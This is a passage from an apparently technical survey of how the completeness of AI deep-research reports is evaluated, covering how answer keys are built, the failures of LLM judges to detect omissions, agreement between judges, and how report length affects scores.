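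The choice of report had an even larger effect when the key came from the same report as the request. Scores rose by 10.5 points out of 100, whereas cutting the key to the same size at random raised them by 1.2. About half of the rise came from the mix of questions. Questions that most analysts address make up a larger share of a key drawn from one report, and the agents do better on those. Random keys with the same mix raised scores by 5.6 points, which leaves 4.9 unexplained.

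Wang and colleagues suggest that a request tends to elicit the analyses its source report emphasised. If so, an evaluator who takes both the request and the key from one report will overestimate how complete the answers are. But some questions in the full key may not suit the firm in the request, in which case the shorter key would be fairer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

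### What the RubricAtlas figures can't show

Wang and colleagues measured the 96% coverage from ten reports against questions from the same pool, so it doesn't show how many important questions the whole pool missed. In a type with 30 reports, a question that only three of them address has a 72% chance of appearing in at least one of ten chosen at random, and a question that 14 address is almost certain to appear. A question that only one report raised would probably have been dropped before the experiment began. The result therefore shows only how many reports it takes to recover the pool's recurring questions.

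Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of circularity by removing each report's own contribution to the key before measuring its coverage, and the median fell only from 54% to 53%. But they always cut down the same finished key rather than building new ones from one, three or ten reports. The data also cover only one language and one field. Ten reports might be too few in a field where experts' practices are less standard than those of financial analysts.

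RubricAtlas's first author, a finance graduate student who also helped design it, carried out the human check. Without seeing the two model judges' verdicts, the author agreed with one judge on 74% of 300 checks and with the other on 72%. The judges had disagreed with each other on an unusually large share of these checks, so agreement on typical checks is probably higher. The author also reviewed 297 cases in which a model had assigned a report's question to one of the key's questions, and found 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong. None of this work tested whether the key was missing any questions or whether its questions suited each request.

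### Criteria that every system fails

Several of the same researchers built an answer key from the reports of the systems under test. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 104 questions from users of a financial research service and collected a report on each question from each of ten commercial systems. Language models then used these reports to write 14,450 candidate criteria, about 139 per question.

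Two filters reduced this number. The first kept a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on whether each of the ten reports for its question met it, which left 3,687 criteria. The second kept a criterion only if at least one report met it and at least one didn't, which left 2,600, or 25 per question.

To justify using models as judges, Luan and colleagues compared them with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. The models and the analysts were each unanimous on 2,867 of these (71%), and in those cases the two groups gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time. Across the whole sample, the majority verdicts of the two groups agreed 90.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Individual models agreed with individual analysts slightly more often (84.8%) than the analysts agreed with each other (81.1%). On this evidence, the models can adequately replace analysts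 in checking criteria that someone has already written.

The first filter is very strict. The models were unanimous on 85% of the sampled verdicts. If every criterion had an independent 85% chance of unanimity on each report, only about a fifth would pass on all ten. The filter therefore probably discards many criteria that are no vaguer than average. It may also keep simple checks more often than demanding ones. In a separate test, one model judged the same reports three times, and its verdicts varied more often for criteria about insight (10%) than for those about following instructions (7%).

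The second filter removes any point that every system missed, though someone measuring completeness would want to know about those points. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives a small example in which two reports on the same question fail the same three criteria, including one about case studies from industry. If those were the only two reports, such a filter would delete all three criteria and make both reports look more complete.

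In *FinResearchBench II*, the filter removed 1,056 criteria that every report met and only 31 that every report failed. The 31 is weak evidence that shared omissions are rare, because the candidate criteria came from the systems' own reports, so a point that no system mentioned had little chance of becoming a candidate. If all ten reports on lead pipes had left out the brass taps, a model reading those reports would have had no particular reason to write a criterion about the taps.

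The second filter does no visible harm to comparisons between systems. The ranking was the same with and without it, and the gap between the best and worst systems grew from 26 to 36 points. But the filter does change what the score means. The best system, Kimi, met 70% of the criteria before this filter and 59% after it, and neither figure estimates how much of the subject Kimi covered. If each question also had five important points that all ten systems missed, adding them to the 25 criteria would lower Kimi's score from 59% to 49%.

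Luan and colleagues also applied the second filter with only seven of the systems at a time, then ranked all ten. The rankings hardly changed, which is good evidence that the filter doesn't favour the systems used to apply it. But the candidates still came from all ten systems' reports, so this test can't reveal anything that all ten left out.

### When people edit a model's draft

TREC's assessors edited a model's drafts, which may have led them to keep its choices. The criteria in ResearcherBench also started from a model's output, according to *DeepResearch RewardBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted insights from discussions, published research and expert opinions. Experts validated these insights, and master's and PhD students in AI then turned them into weighted criteria.

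In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), software developers followed a similar procedure to edit model-written rubrics for judging code repairs. They corrected criteria that were too closely fitted to the known repair in ten rubrics and removed factual errors or made-up details in nine. No draft needed a complete rewrite, which the paper presents as a sign that the drafts were useful. That may well be right, but developers anchored to the drafts would also have been reluctant to start again.

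In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) argues that reviewing a model's proposals leads to rubber-stamping, because reviewers see the machine's answer before they have formed their own. Dietz cites research in which people accepted a machine's judgment even when it was wrong. But people working alone get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go.

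Dietz's alternative is a tool in which the expert always acts first and the model may not propose points of its own. The expert reads anonymous answers in random order, then highlights an important passage or types a note. One note about Mexico reads "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A model then turns the note into a question that a judge can check. The expert can edit the question's wording and see which answers it would match before adding it to the key.

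This should reduce anchoring to a model's list, but the expert still reads the systems' answers, so a point they all omit will enter the key only if the expert already knows it and adds it. Dietz acknowledges that the answers can introduce bias. The paper presents a prototype and does not test whether people write more complete keys with it.

The evidence on anchoring in answer keys is thin, since TREC's comparison of edited and handwritten keys was inconclusive. A better experiment would have some experts write a key unaided and others edit a draft key for the same question, then ask a third group which important points each key lacked.

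### Experts or many documents

The best argument for an expert-written key is that experts can recognise important points that hardly anyone mentions. They can also include things they have learned from practice and never seen in print. Human criteria also led to more accurate choices between answers, at least for the general prompts in *RubricBench*.

An expert-written key usually contains the choices of one or a few people. RubricAtlas suggests that these choices can be narrow, since even a professional's full report covers only about half of the questions that colleagues address. Experts can also get the weights wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria that a panel simulated by GPT-5.5 judged less essential, though in some of these cases the expert may have been right.

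An answer key drawn from many documents depends less on one person's choices. The median question in RubricAtlas is supported by 14 reports and nine institutions, and anyone with access to the reports can trace the question to them. The same questions apply to every firm of the same type, so the work of building the key is spread over many requests.

The main objection, which Wang and colleagues accept, is that how often reports address a question doesn't show how important it is. They gave double weight to questions that only a minority of reports address, but this doesn't help when a question is missing from the key. If someone mined reports from 30 towns that had replaced their lead pipes, and only two warned about brass taps, the warning would fall below the three-report minimum and be kept only if someone noticed its value. Mining also needs a large stock of comparable expert reports,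 which many subjects don't have. Wang and colleagues have not tested their key directly against one that a model wrote for each request, so their preference for mining over generation is based on argument.

| Source of the key | What it is likely to miss | How an evaluator could look for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Matters outside that person's experience | Ask a second expert to write a list before seeing the first |
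| One reference report | Analyses its author had no reason to attempt | Add reports on similar subjects by other institutions |
| A model working from the prompt | Unstated requirements and specialist detail | Compare it with an expert's key for a sample of questions |
| The answers under test | Anything that every system omits | Add points from sources the systems didn't write |
| Many expert documents | Rare points and a profession's shared blind spots | Have a specialist review the points that were dropped for rarity |

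Experts and mined documents have different weaknesses, so an evaluator with the resources to use both should do so. The experts should write their own list before seeing the mined one, because otherwise they may do little more than approve it. The evaluator can then compare the two lists and examine every point that appears in only one. Some of these points will be trivial, but a warning like the one about brass taps is most likely to be among them, and keeping only the points on both lists would discard it.

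## How model judges check for points and why they miss absent ones

Once the key exists, a judge has to decide which of its points an answer contains. If the judge is given a specific check, such as whether the answer warns that digging can temporarily raise lead levels, it can look for that warning and answer no if there isn't one. A judge asked only whether the answer is complete has to come up with the warning itself before it can find that it's missing.

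### How RACE scores comprehensiveness

*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and scores the reports with a method named RACE. The benchmark has no expert-written key, so the criteria for a comprehensive report come from a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each task, the judge sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, then writes weighted, task-specific criteria for each of these qualities.

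The judge next reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and gives both a mark on every criterion. The developers added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give uniformly high marks. The weighted marks produce a total for each report, and the final score is

score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

A report that matches the reference scores 0.50. If the reference averages 8 out of 10 and the report averages 6, the score is 6/14 = 0.43, and a report that averages 9 scores 9/17 = 0.53. The score is the report's share of the two averages added together, not the percentage of points it covered. In the benchmark's first results, from June 2025, Gemini's agent scored 48.5 out of 100 on comprehensiveness, OpenAI's 46.9 and Perplexity's 40.7. If the developers used the same formula for each quality, Perplexity's marks for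 comprehensiveness were about 69% of the reference's.

The judge can notice some omissions by comparing the report with the reference, for example if only the reference explains who pays for the pipe on private land. It may also catch a missing point that one of its own criteria mentions. But if neither the criteria nor the reference mentions brass taps, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge to notice that the report omits them. A report that does mention the taps can score above the reference if the judge recognises that the extra point matters.

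The choice of reference also affects the ranking. The references came from Gemini Deep Research, one of the agents under test, and the judge was also a Gemini model, so agents that pick the same topics as Gemini may have an advantage.

To validate RACE, its developers had three experts score each report that four agents wrote on 50 of the Chinese tasks. The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better.

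| Method | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports |
|---|---|
| RACE | 71.3% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| A plain request for a score | 58.9% |
| Experts with each other | 68.4% |

Both the reference and the tailored criteria seem to help. The reported correlation between RACE's average scores for the agents and the experts' scores is 0.995, but it was calculated from only four agents, and the plain request reached 0.989. None of these tests measured whether removing something important from a report lowered its comprehensiveness score.

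*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) builds on the same tasks with refined prompts and structured checklists, so its evaluation is closer to checking answers against a list.

### Deleted lines in AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can spot missing text when given the complete original. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. Each of 14 models received the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines, which a simple program can do perfectly.

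The score was F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model named with the share of its named lines that were actually missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 70%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omission in a long report may be especially hard for them to find.

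Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models by inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. With deletions, they had scored 30% to 74% on the poems and 29% to 36% on the code. Part of this gap may come from the choice of insertions, since a line about Harry Potter is out of place in a list of code changes. A fairer comparison would have inserted lines that fit the text.

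Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of text to other pieces. The proposed explanation is that a model can attend to an inserted line but has no position to attend to when a line is deleted. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude's average rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%.

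This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The marker also shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. An evaluator can't use such markers on a research report, because placing them requires knowing where the gaps are. The models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

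### Omissions in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested judges on a task much closer to evaluating a report. AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft notes, and a judge compares each note with the transcript. The judge has to identify missing facts by their meaning, without a complete note to compare against.

The first difficulty was finding correct notes. Public collections pair transcripts with clinicians' notes, but when the team checked 98 of these notes against their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. Using these notes as answer keys would have carried their errors into the scores.

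The team therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the note until it matched the list, and made copies with one error each. The benchmark has 500 pairs of a correct note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy lacks the main statement of one fact, and in the other 202 it has something added or altered. The main results use 495 of the pairs.

Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Of the benchmark pairs used for the main results, 150 omit the fact entirely, 86 keep a fragment of it, and 57 still state it elsewhere in the note. In this last group, for example, the examination section may no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still cite.

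Eight judge designs covered every combination of three two-way choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The main measure is how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.50. Across the eight designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

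In practice, a judge sees one note and has no matching note to compare it with. The table shows five of the designs, with the share of notes that each one flagged on its own.

| Judge's task and form of answer | Additions and alterations, paired | Omissions, paired | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
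| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Asking about completeness made the yes/no judges flag far more notes, including a third of the correct ones. The scoring judges rarely flagged anything. No design separated incomplete notes from complete ones well enough to be useful.

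### Remedies that changed little

Voting raised the paired result for omissions by an average of only 0.036. Rewording the instructions had mixed effects. One judge's original instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 13% to 26% without increasing false alarms. But false alarms were already at 12%, and the paired result was still only 0.56.

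Fox and colleagues also used a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. Its most promising gain came on the notes used to select prompts and disappeared on notes the program had not used.

Two results suggest that the choice of model and its settings matter more than these remedies. The eight designs ran on a GPT-family model with no reasoning effort and a tight limit on answer length. Letting one design reason at length raised its paired result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini-family judge with one of the same prompts flagged about 20% of incomplete notes and at most 4% of correct ones, though it was still far better at spotting added or altered content (0.96) than omissions (0.68). Both families were therefore weaker on omissions, but the finding that these designs fail on single notes applies only to the GPT-family model.

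### Listing the facts first

Two methods that replace the open question with a list of checks did better. In the first, a model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step drops weak or repeated facts, leaving about 38, and grades those by severity. The judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones.

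The second method uses a single call, with a prompt from an earlier prompt search that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each. The judge's reasoning budget had previously been too small to follow these instructions. With a large budget, it caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes, with false alarms at 6.2%. It also caught 59% of the critical omissions, compared with 40% for the first method. However, it flagged a note only by scoring it below 10, whereas the first method named the missing fact.

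These are large improvements on the original designs, but both methods still missed more than 60% of the incomplete notes.

Giving the judge a list accounted for only about a third of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge with an ordinary prompt had a paired result of 0.57. When the prompt included the list but still asked for one overall score, the result was 0.63, a gain within normal variation between runs. When the judge gave a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list, the result was 0.79. An evaluator who pastes an answer key into a prompt and asks for a completeness score out of 10 may therefore get little benefit from the key.

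Averaging the verdicts also hid important omissions. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and incomplete notes 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the percentage. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a cut-off based on this average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A nugget recall score has the same weakness, so the vital points are worth checking separately.

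Both methods usually missed the removal of a fact from one part of a note when the note still stated it elsewhere. The single prompt flagged 53% of the notes from which the fact had disappeared, 28% of those that kept a fragment of it and 7% of those that still stated it elsewhere. The rule about critical facts caught none of the last group. Such a miss is a failure in a clinical note, because a later reader may look for the finding under a particular heading, but a research report usually deserves credit for a point it states in full anywhere. For completeness scores, the drop from 53% to 28% when only a fragment survives is more worrying.

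### How far to trust the study

Fox's contact address is at a company, Composo, which could benefit from evidence that a new design outperforms the usual ones. One of the judges in the study came from the team's own production system, but it also did badly, with a paired result of 0.52 for omissions. The team also released the benchmark, the prompts and all the judgements for others to check.

A more specific objection is that the first method closely resembles the way the team built the benchmark, since both start by listing the facts in a transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, separated the pairs about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the first method and the best ordinary judge had disagreed. The physician, who didn't know which verdict came from which judge, sided with the first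 method every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician is one of the paper's authors.

The team chose the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results, and none of the cut-offs from the benchmark worked on notes from commercial scribes without adjustment. The detection rates may therefore not hold elsewhere, but there is good evidence that separate checks work better than an open question, at least for notes of this kind.

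### Where a research question differs

Everything a clinical note should record is in the consultation transcript, so a model can look for omissions by reading one document from beginning to end. In a test on consultations the team had written itself, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed.

No such document exists for the town council's question about lead pipes. The relevant facts are spread over regulations, engineering studies and other towns' experience, and nobody can say where the search should stop. A program that lists facts from retrieved documents can miss relevant ones, so someone may still have to supply the point about brass taps before a judge can check for it. The detection rates from the clinical study therefore can't be used to estimate how many important omissions an evaluator would find in a research report.

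Someone also has to decide which facts on a long list a good note can omit. The cruder recipe extracted about 62 facts per consultation without filtering them, and it flagged 98.7% of the correct notes for leaving something out. For clinical notes, the team could write a guide to severity based on the risk to the patient. Readers of a research answer may have quite different needs, so it is harder to say which omissions matter.

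### Choices in a listed check

Judges can check one criterion per call or many at once. RACE gives the judge every criterion together, AutoNuggetizer gives it up to ten nuggets at a time, and *Autorubric* makes a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the verdict on another, but they make the judge reread a long report for every criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same judges both ways on short answers, dialogues and essays. Their main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared errors stayed the same, so separate calls may matter less than the number of evaluators recommending them suggests.

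Evaluators also choose which verdicts a judge can give. In ResearchRubrics, agreement between models and people was higher without a middle verdict, although part of the increase came from how the comparison was set up. On longer scales, the numbers themselves can influence the judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing scales so that 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent", then converting the scores back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict either way.

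Kim and colleagues also ran the original scale twice to account for ordinary inconsistency. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90% of the time, but matched it only 65% of the time after they reversed the scale. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. This favours yes-or-no checks, which have no numerical scale, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether such checks have similar quirks.

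Some programs also let the judge mark a criterion as impossible to assess. By default, *Autorubric* leaves these criteria out of the score. This makes sense when checking whether a claim is accurate, but it can inflate a completeness score, because a listed point that the report never discusses should count as missing. Suppose a key has ten equally weighted points, and the judge marks six as met, one as unmet and three as impossible to assess because the report never discusses them. Leaving out the three gives 6/7 = 0.86, while counting them as missing gives 6/10 = 0.60.

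### How a vague mention can pass

Suppose a report tells the council that residents "may notice temporary effects on water quality" during the work, while the point in the key is that digging can raise lead levels for a time. A lenient judge may accept the sentence because it mentions a temporary problem with the water at the right stage of the work. But the sentence doesn't mention lead, and a resident might take it to mean cloudy water.

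The clinical study suggests that judges can miss an omission when part of the fact remains. The single prompt caught about half as many omissions when part of the fact remained as when all of it was missing. Judges can also be too strict. In 2024, AutoNuggetizer withheld full credit from many nuggets that assessors had accepted.

A more precise criterion helps with the vague sentence. It could require the report to say that lead levels in tap water can rise during or after the work. The evaluator could also require the judge to quote the passage that meets the criterion. A program can then confirm that the quotation is in the report, and a person can quickly see that "temporary effects on water quality" is too vague to meet it.

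A judge can't quote a passage to show that a fact is absent. The clinical pipeline therefore looks again for each fact the judge marked absent and checks any passage it finds. This guards against overlooking a fact. Quotations for positive verdicts help prevent a different error, marking a fact as present on too little evidence.

But asking a judge for reasons doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared several ways of grading medical conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark that includes physicians' verdicts. Judges given the benchmark's official instructions, which ask for an explanation before the verdict, agreed least with the physicians. Those instructions also differed in other ways, so the request for an explanation may not have caused the lower agreement.

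### Errors that remain

College chemistry answers give a rough idea of how often judges get a listed check wrong. Teaching assistants had marked whether each answer, averaging about 120 words, contained particular points. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, three inexpensive models from 2026 matched the assistants' verdicts 76% to 79% of the time. *Autorubric* had reached 78% with another model, and 81% when the judge first saw five graded examples. A small model that earlier researchers had trained for this task reached 87%.

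An error rate of about one in five can distort a score considerably. If a judge is right 80% of the time about both present and absent points, an answer with 90% of the points will score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on average, and an answer with 30% of the points will score 0.38. The better answer still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. This is one reason a judge can rank systems well and still estimate the completeness of their answers poorly.

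Deep-research reports are much longer than chemistry answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a set of texts averaging about 9,250 tokens (word fragments), with expert judgements. Model judges evaluated the texts with a rubric, reference material, both or neither.

The table shows how often three of the judges ranked pairs of texts in the same order as the experts did. RealDeepResearch is a new collection of 640 reports, and the last two columns cover the content of scientific surveys. A tie counts as correct only if the judge and the experts both gave one, so guessing doesn't necessarily score 50%.

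| Judge | DeepResearch Bench, no help | With rubric | RealDeepResearch, no help | With rubric | Survey content, no help | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 71% | 36% | 44% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 72% | 44% | 57% | 78% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 51% | 56% | 75% | 65% |

Rubrics helped all three judges with research reports, especially on DeepResearch Bench, but made them worse at ranking the content of surveys. Reference material added little on DeepResearch Bench once these judges had a rubric. The judges compared whole texts, so these results don't measure how well they find individual points.

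### Agreement among judges

Many evaluators use a second model to check the first. *Autorubric* did this for ResearcherBench, where two judges each gave 2,793 verdicts on the reports of three agents. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, but gave quite different coverage scores:

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 |
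| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The choice of judge changed OpenAI's score by 0.15 and Grok's by only 0.04, so subtracting a fixed amount from the higher set of scores wouldn't make the two sets comparable. When the developers compared the agents question by question, Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini.

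The judges disagreed on 28% of criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth. Simple checks for content seem easier to agree on. Nobody compared these verdicts with human ones, so the figures can't show which judge was right, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

Model judges often make the same errors in the tests that have human verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers, on seven sets of texts with graded criteria. The four judges agreed more with each other than with people on every set. For one collection of assistant replies, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, averaged 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the human ratings.

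When Jev was wrong but most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On most of the sets, the judges gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. The human raters also disagreed with each other a good deal on some sets. Both problems are more likely with graded opinions than with a check for one named fact, so listed checks may lead to fewer shared errors.

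Clearer rubric wording can make model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim had five judges from three companies apply rubrics, then had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the clauses they disagreed on most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. But agreement with the experts' ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

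The rewriting model wasn't given the experts' ratings, so it could make a clause less ambiguous but choose a reading the experts didn't intend. For example, it might rewrite "warns about effects on water quality" so that any mention of cloudy or discoloured water satisfies it. All five judges could then agree that a report had given the warning, even if the report didn't tell the council about the lead.

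## How answer length affects completeness scores

Judges' errors matter more when they favour one kind of answer, and long answers are the most likely to benefit. When Sharma and colleagues tested three agents on ResearchRubrics, the agents that wrote longer reports scored higher. Gemini scored highest and averaged about 7,500 words per report, ChatGPT came a close second with about 6,300, and Perplexity was well behind with about 1,800. Sharma and colleagues think longer reports often do better because they meet more criteria, not necessarily because judges like long text. Three agents are too few to settle this, since they also differ in skill.

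### Three reasons for a higher score

A longer answer may contain more of the listed points. Explaining to the town council who pays for the pipe on private land takes extra sentences, and an answer that includes this information deserves the credit.

Extra text also gives the judge more chances to accept a loose match. Suppose two answers each omit four of the ten points in a key, and each paragraph has a 1% chance of leading the judge to credit any given missing point. The judge then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of wrongly crediting each missing point if the answer has ten paragraphs, and a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance if it has 40. On average, these mistakes add 0.04 to the short answer's score and 0.13 to the long one's.

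Finally, some judges favour long text regardless of its content. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) cites earlier research in which model judges choosing between two answers favoured longer ones. When a judge checks a report against a list of points, the same bias could make it more lenient on every point if the report looks thorough.

Longer answers can score higher on completeness because they cover more of the required information. Loose matching and a preference for long text can also raise their scores, but only these two effects are errors. A correction that removes the whole association between length and score therefore also removes credit that longer answers have earned.

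### Why recall never falls when an answer grows

Adding a sentence to an answer may cover another nugget, but it doesn't change the number of nuggets in the key. If the judge makes no mistakes, the extra sentence can therefore raise recall but not lower it, unless the scoring rule withdraws credit when an answer contradicts a listed point.

An agent could attach 50 pages of loosely related notes to a good report on lead pipes without lowering its completeness score. The score might even rise if the notes mentioned a point the report had missed. The council would have to read all 50 pages, and TREC's 2003 length allowance was an attempt to account for this extra reading in the score.

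### What happens when someone deletes or pads text

RubricAtlas, the answer key that Wang and colleagues mined from Chinese financial reports, provides some of the best evidence on length because they also changed reports and rescored them. They first used a regression to estimate how completeness scores, which run from 0 to 100, varied with length. The regression controlled for each report's agent and task, so the result doesn't simply reflect better agents writing more.

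Scores rose by 9.2 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of report length when the judge was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 5.7 when it was GPT-6-luna. The expected gain from doubling a report's length is 6.4 points with the DeepSeek judge (9.2 × ln 2) and 4.0 with the GPT judge (5.7 × ln 2). Under the DeepSeek judge, only 4.0 points separated the first agent from the seventh, so a 6.4-point difference could easily change the ranking.

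Longer reports might also come from more thorough research. But when Wang and colleagues controlled for the number of web pages an agent had read, the DeepSeek slope fell only from 9.2 to 8.6. Page count is a crude measure of thoroughness, since an agent can read many pages and learn little from them.

To test whether scores depended on content, the researchers chose one question for each of 30 reports and deleted every passage that answered it. Across the 27 chosen questions that remained in the final key, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the GPT judge. Scores fell on 20 of these questions with one judge and 22 with the other.

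Deleting text also shortens a report, which could itself lower scores. However, scores on questions that did not rely on the deleted text changed by about 0.03 on average, about as much as when the judges scored an unchanged report twice. The loss therefore came mainly from the missing content.

The researchers then made the same 30 reports 40% longer by adding text from an unrelated kind of financial research or by duplicating paragraphs. The table shows the average change in score, with 95% confidence intervals.

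| Added text | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

These figures compare the padded reports with a second scoring of the unpadded ones. The second scoring mattered because the DeepSeek judge scored the unpadded reports 2.5 points lower that time. Compared with the first scoring of the unpadded reports, the padded ones would have appeared to lose 1.4 or 2.1 points.

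None of the four gains is distinguishable from zero, but the test is too small to rule out a modest reward for padding. If all added text had the effect estimated by the regression, making a report 40% longer would add 9.2 × ln 1.4 = 3.1 points with the DeepSeek judge and 1.9 with the GPT judge. Three of the four intervals include the predicted gain for the same judge, and the exception is duplicated text with the DeepSeek judge.

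### The kind of padding that remains untested

Irrelevant text is also an easy test for this scoring method, because the judge first selects the passages that seem to answer a question and then bases its verdicts on those passages alone. It will rarely select a paragraph about a different kind of research, and a duplicated paragraph adds no new evidence even if the judge selects it.

Empty text is much more likely to earn credit when it is on the right subject. A report on lead pipes might say, "Towns should weigh the costs, health risks and needs of residents carefully at every stage." The judge could select this sentence for several questions and accept it as a loose match for a point about cost or health. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this kind of expansion. Their results are therefore evidence against a large reward for length alone, but they provide little evidence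 about vague sentences that resemble a listed point.

To test directly whether length affects the score, an editor would make two new versions of one report. One would be shorter but keep every listed point, and the other would be longer, with extra on-topic sentences that add no listed points. A second person would confirm that all three versions contain the same listed points. A judge that responds only to content should give them the same score, apart from its usual variation.

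The two judges' scores suggest that content isn't the whole explanation. Both judges scored the same reports, so differences in content can't explain why one slope is 9.2 and the other 5.7. Across the ten agents, the gap between the DeepSeek and GPT scores also tended to be wider for agents that wrote longer reports (correlation 0.82). The DeepSeek judge may accept more loose matches in long reports, or the GPT judge may miss more of the points they contain. The scores alone can't show which judge is more accurate.

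### Why DEER finds almost no association

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *DEER*. For their benchmark, experts turned difficult exam questions into 50 requests for reports across 13 fields. Sixteen systems, ranging from plain language models to deep-research agents, wrote 800 reports. A model judge scored them using a fixed 101-item rubric and a task-specific list of what an expert would expect.

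Across all 800 reports, the Pearson correlation between word count and quality, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was −0.02. The Spearman correlation, which compares their rankings, was 0.10. With so many reports, 0.10 is statistically significant but still very weak.

An overall figure near zero could hide opposite effects on different tasks, so Han and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each task from its 16 reports:

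| Correlation within a task | Tasks, Pearson | Tasks, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.4 to −0.2 | 3 | 7 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 36 | 32 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 7 |
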